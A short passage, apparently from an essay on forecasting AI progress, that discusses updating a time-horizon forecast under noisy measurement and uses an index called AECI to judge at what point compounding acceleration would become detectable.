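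The central forecast for the end of the year would rise from 48 hours to 57. When the measurement is this noisy, even a result above all three lines justifies only a modest change, much less than Cotra's move from 24 hours to over 100. The weights here are round numbers, so their closeness to the later figures is partly luck. Fixing them beforehand prevents the forecaster from switching slopes because of one surprising model.

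Anthropic's AECI, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025, is a suitable measure for the feedback argument. If progress stays at twice that pace, the score should rise by 30 points in the next year. If progress compounds, with the pace doubling again over the year, the score should rise by about 43 points. If the acceleration was temporary, it should rise by about 15. After six months, the score would have risen by 15 points at the steady double pace and by 18 with compounding, a difference too small to detect when scores are accurate only to about 3 points. The gap would reach 13 points after a year, so a year is a better point than six months at which to judge whether progress is compounding.
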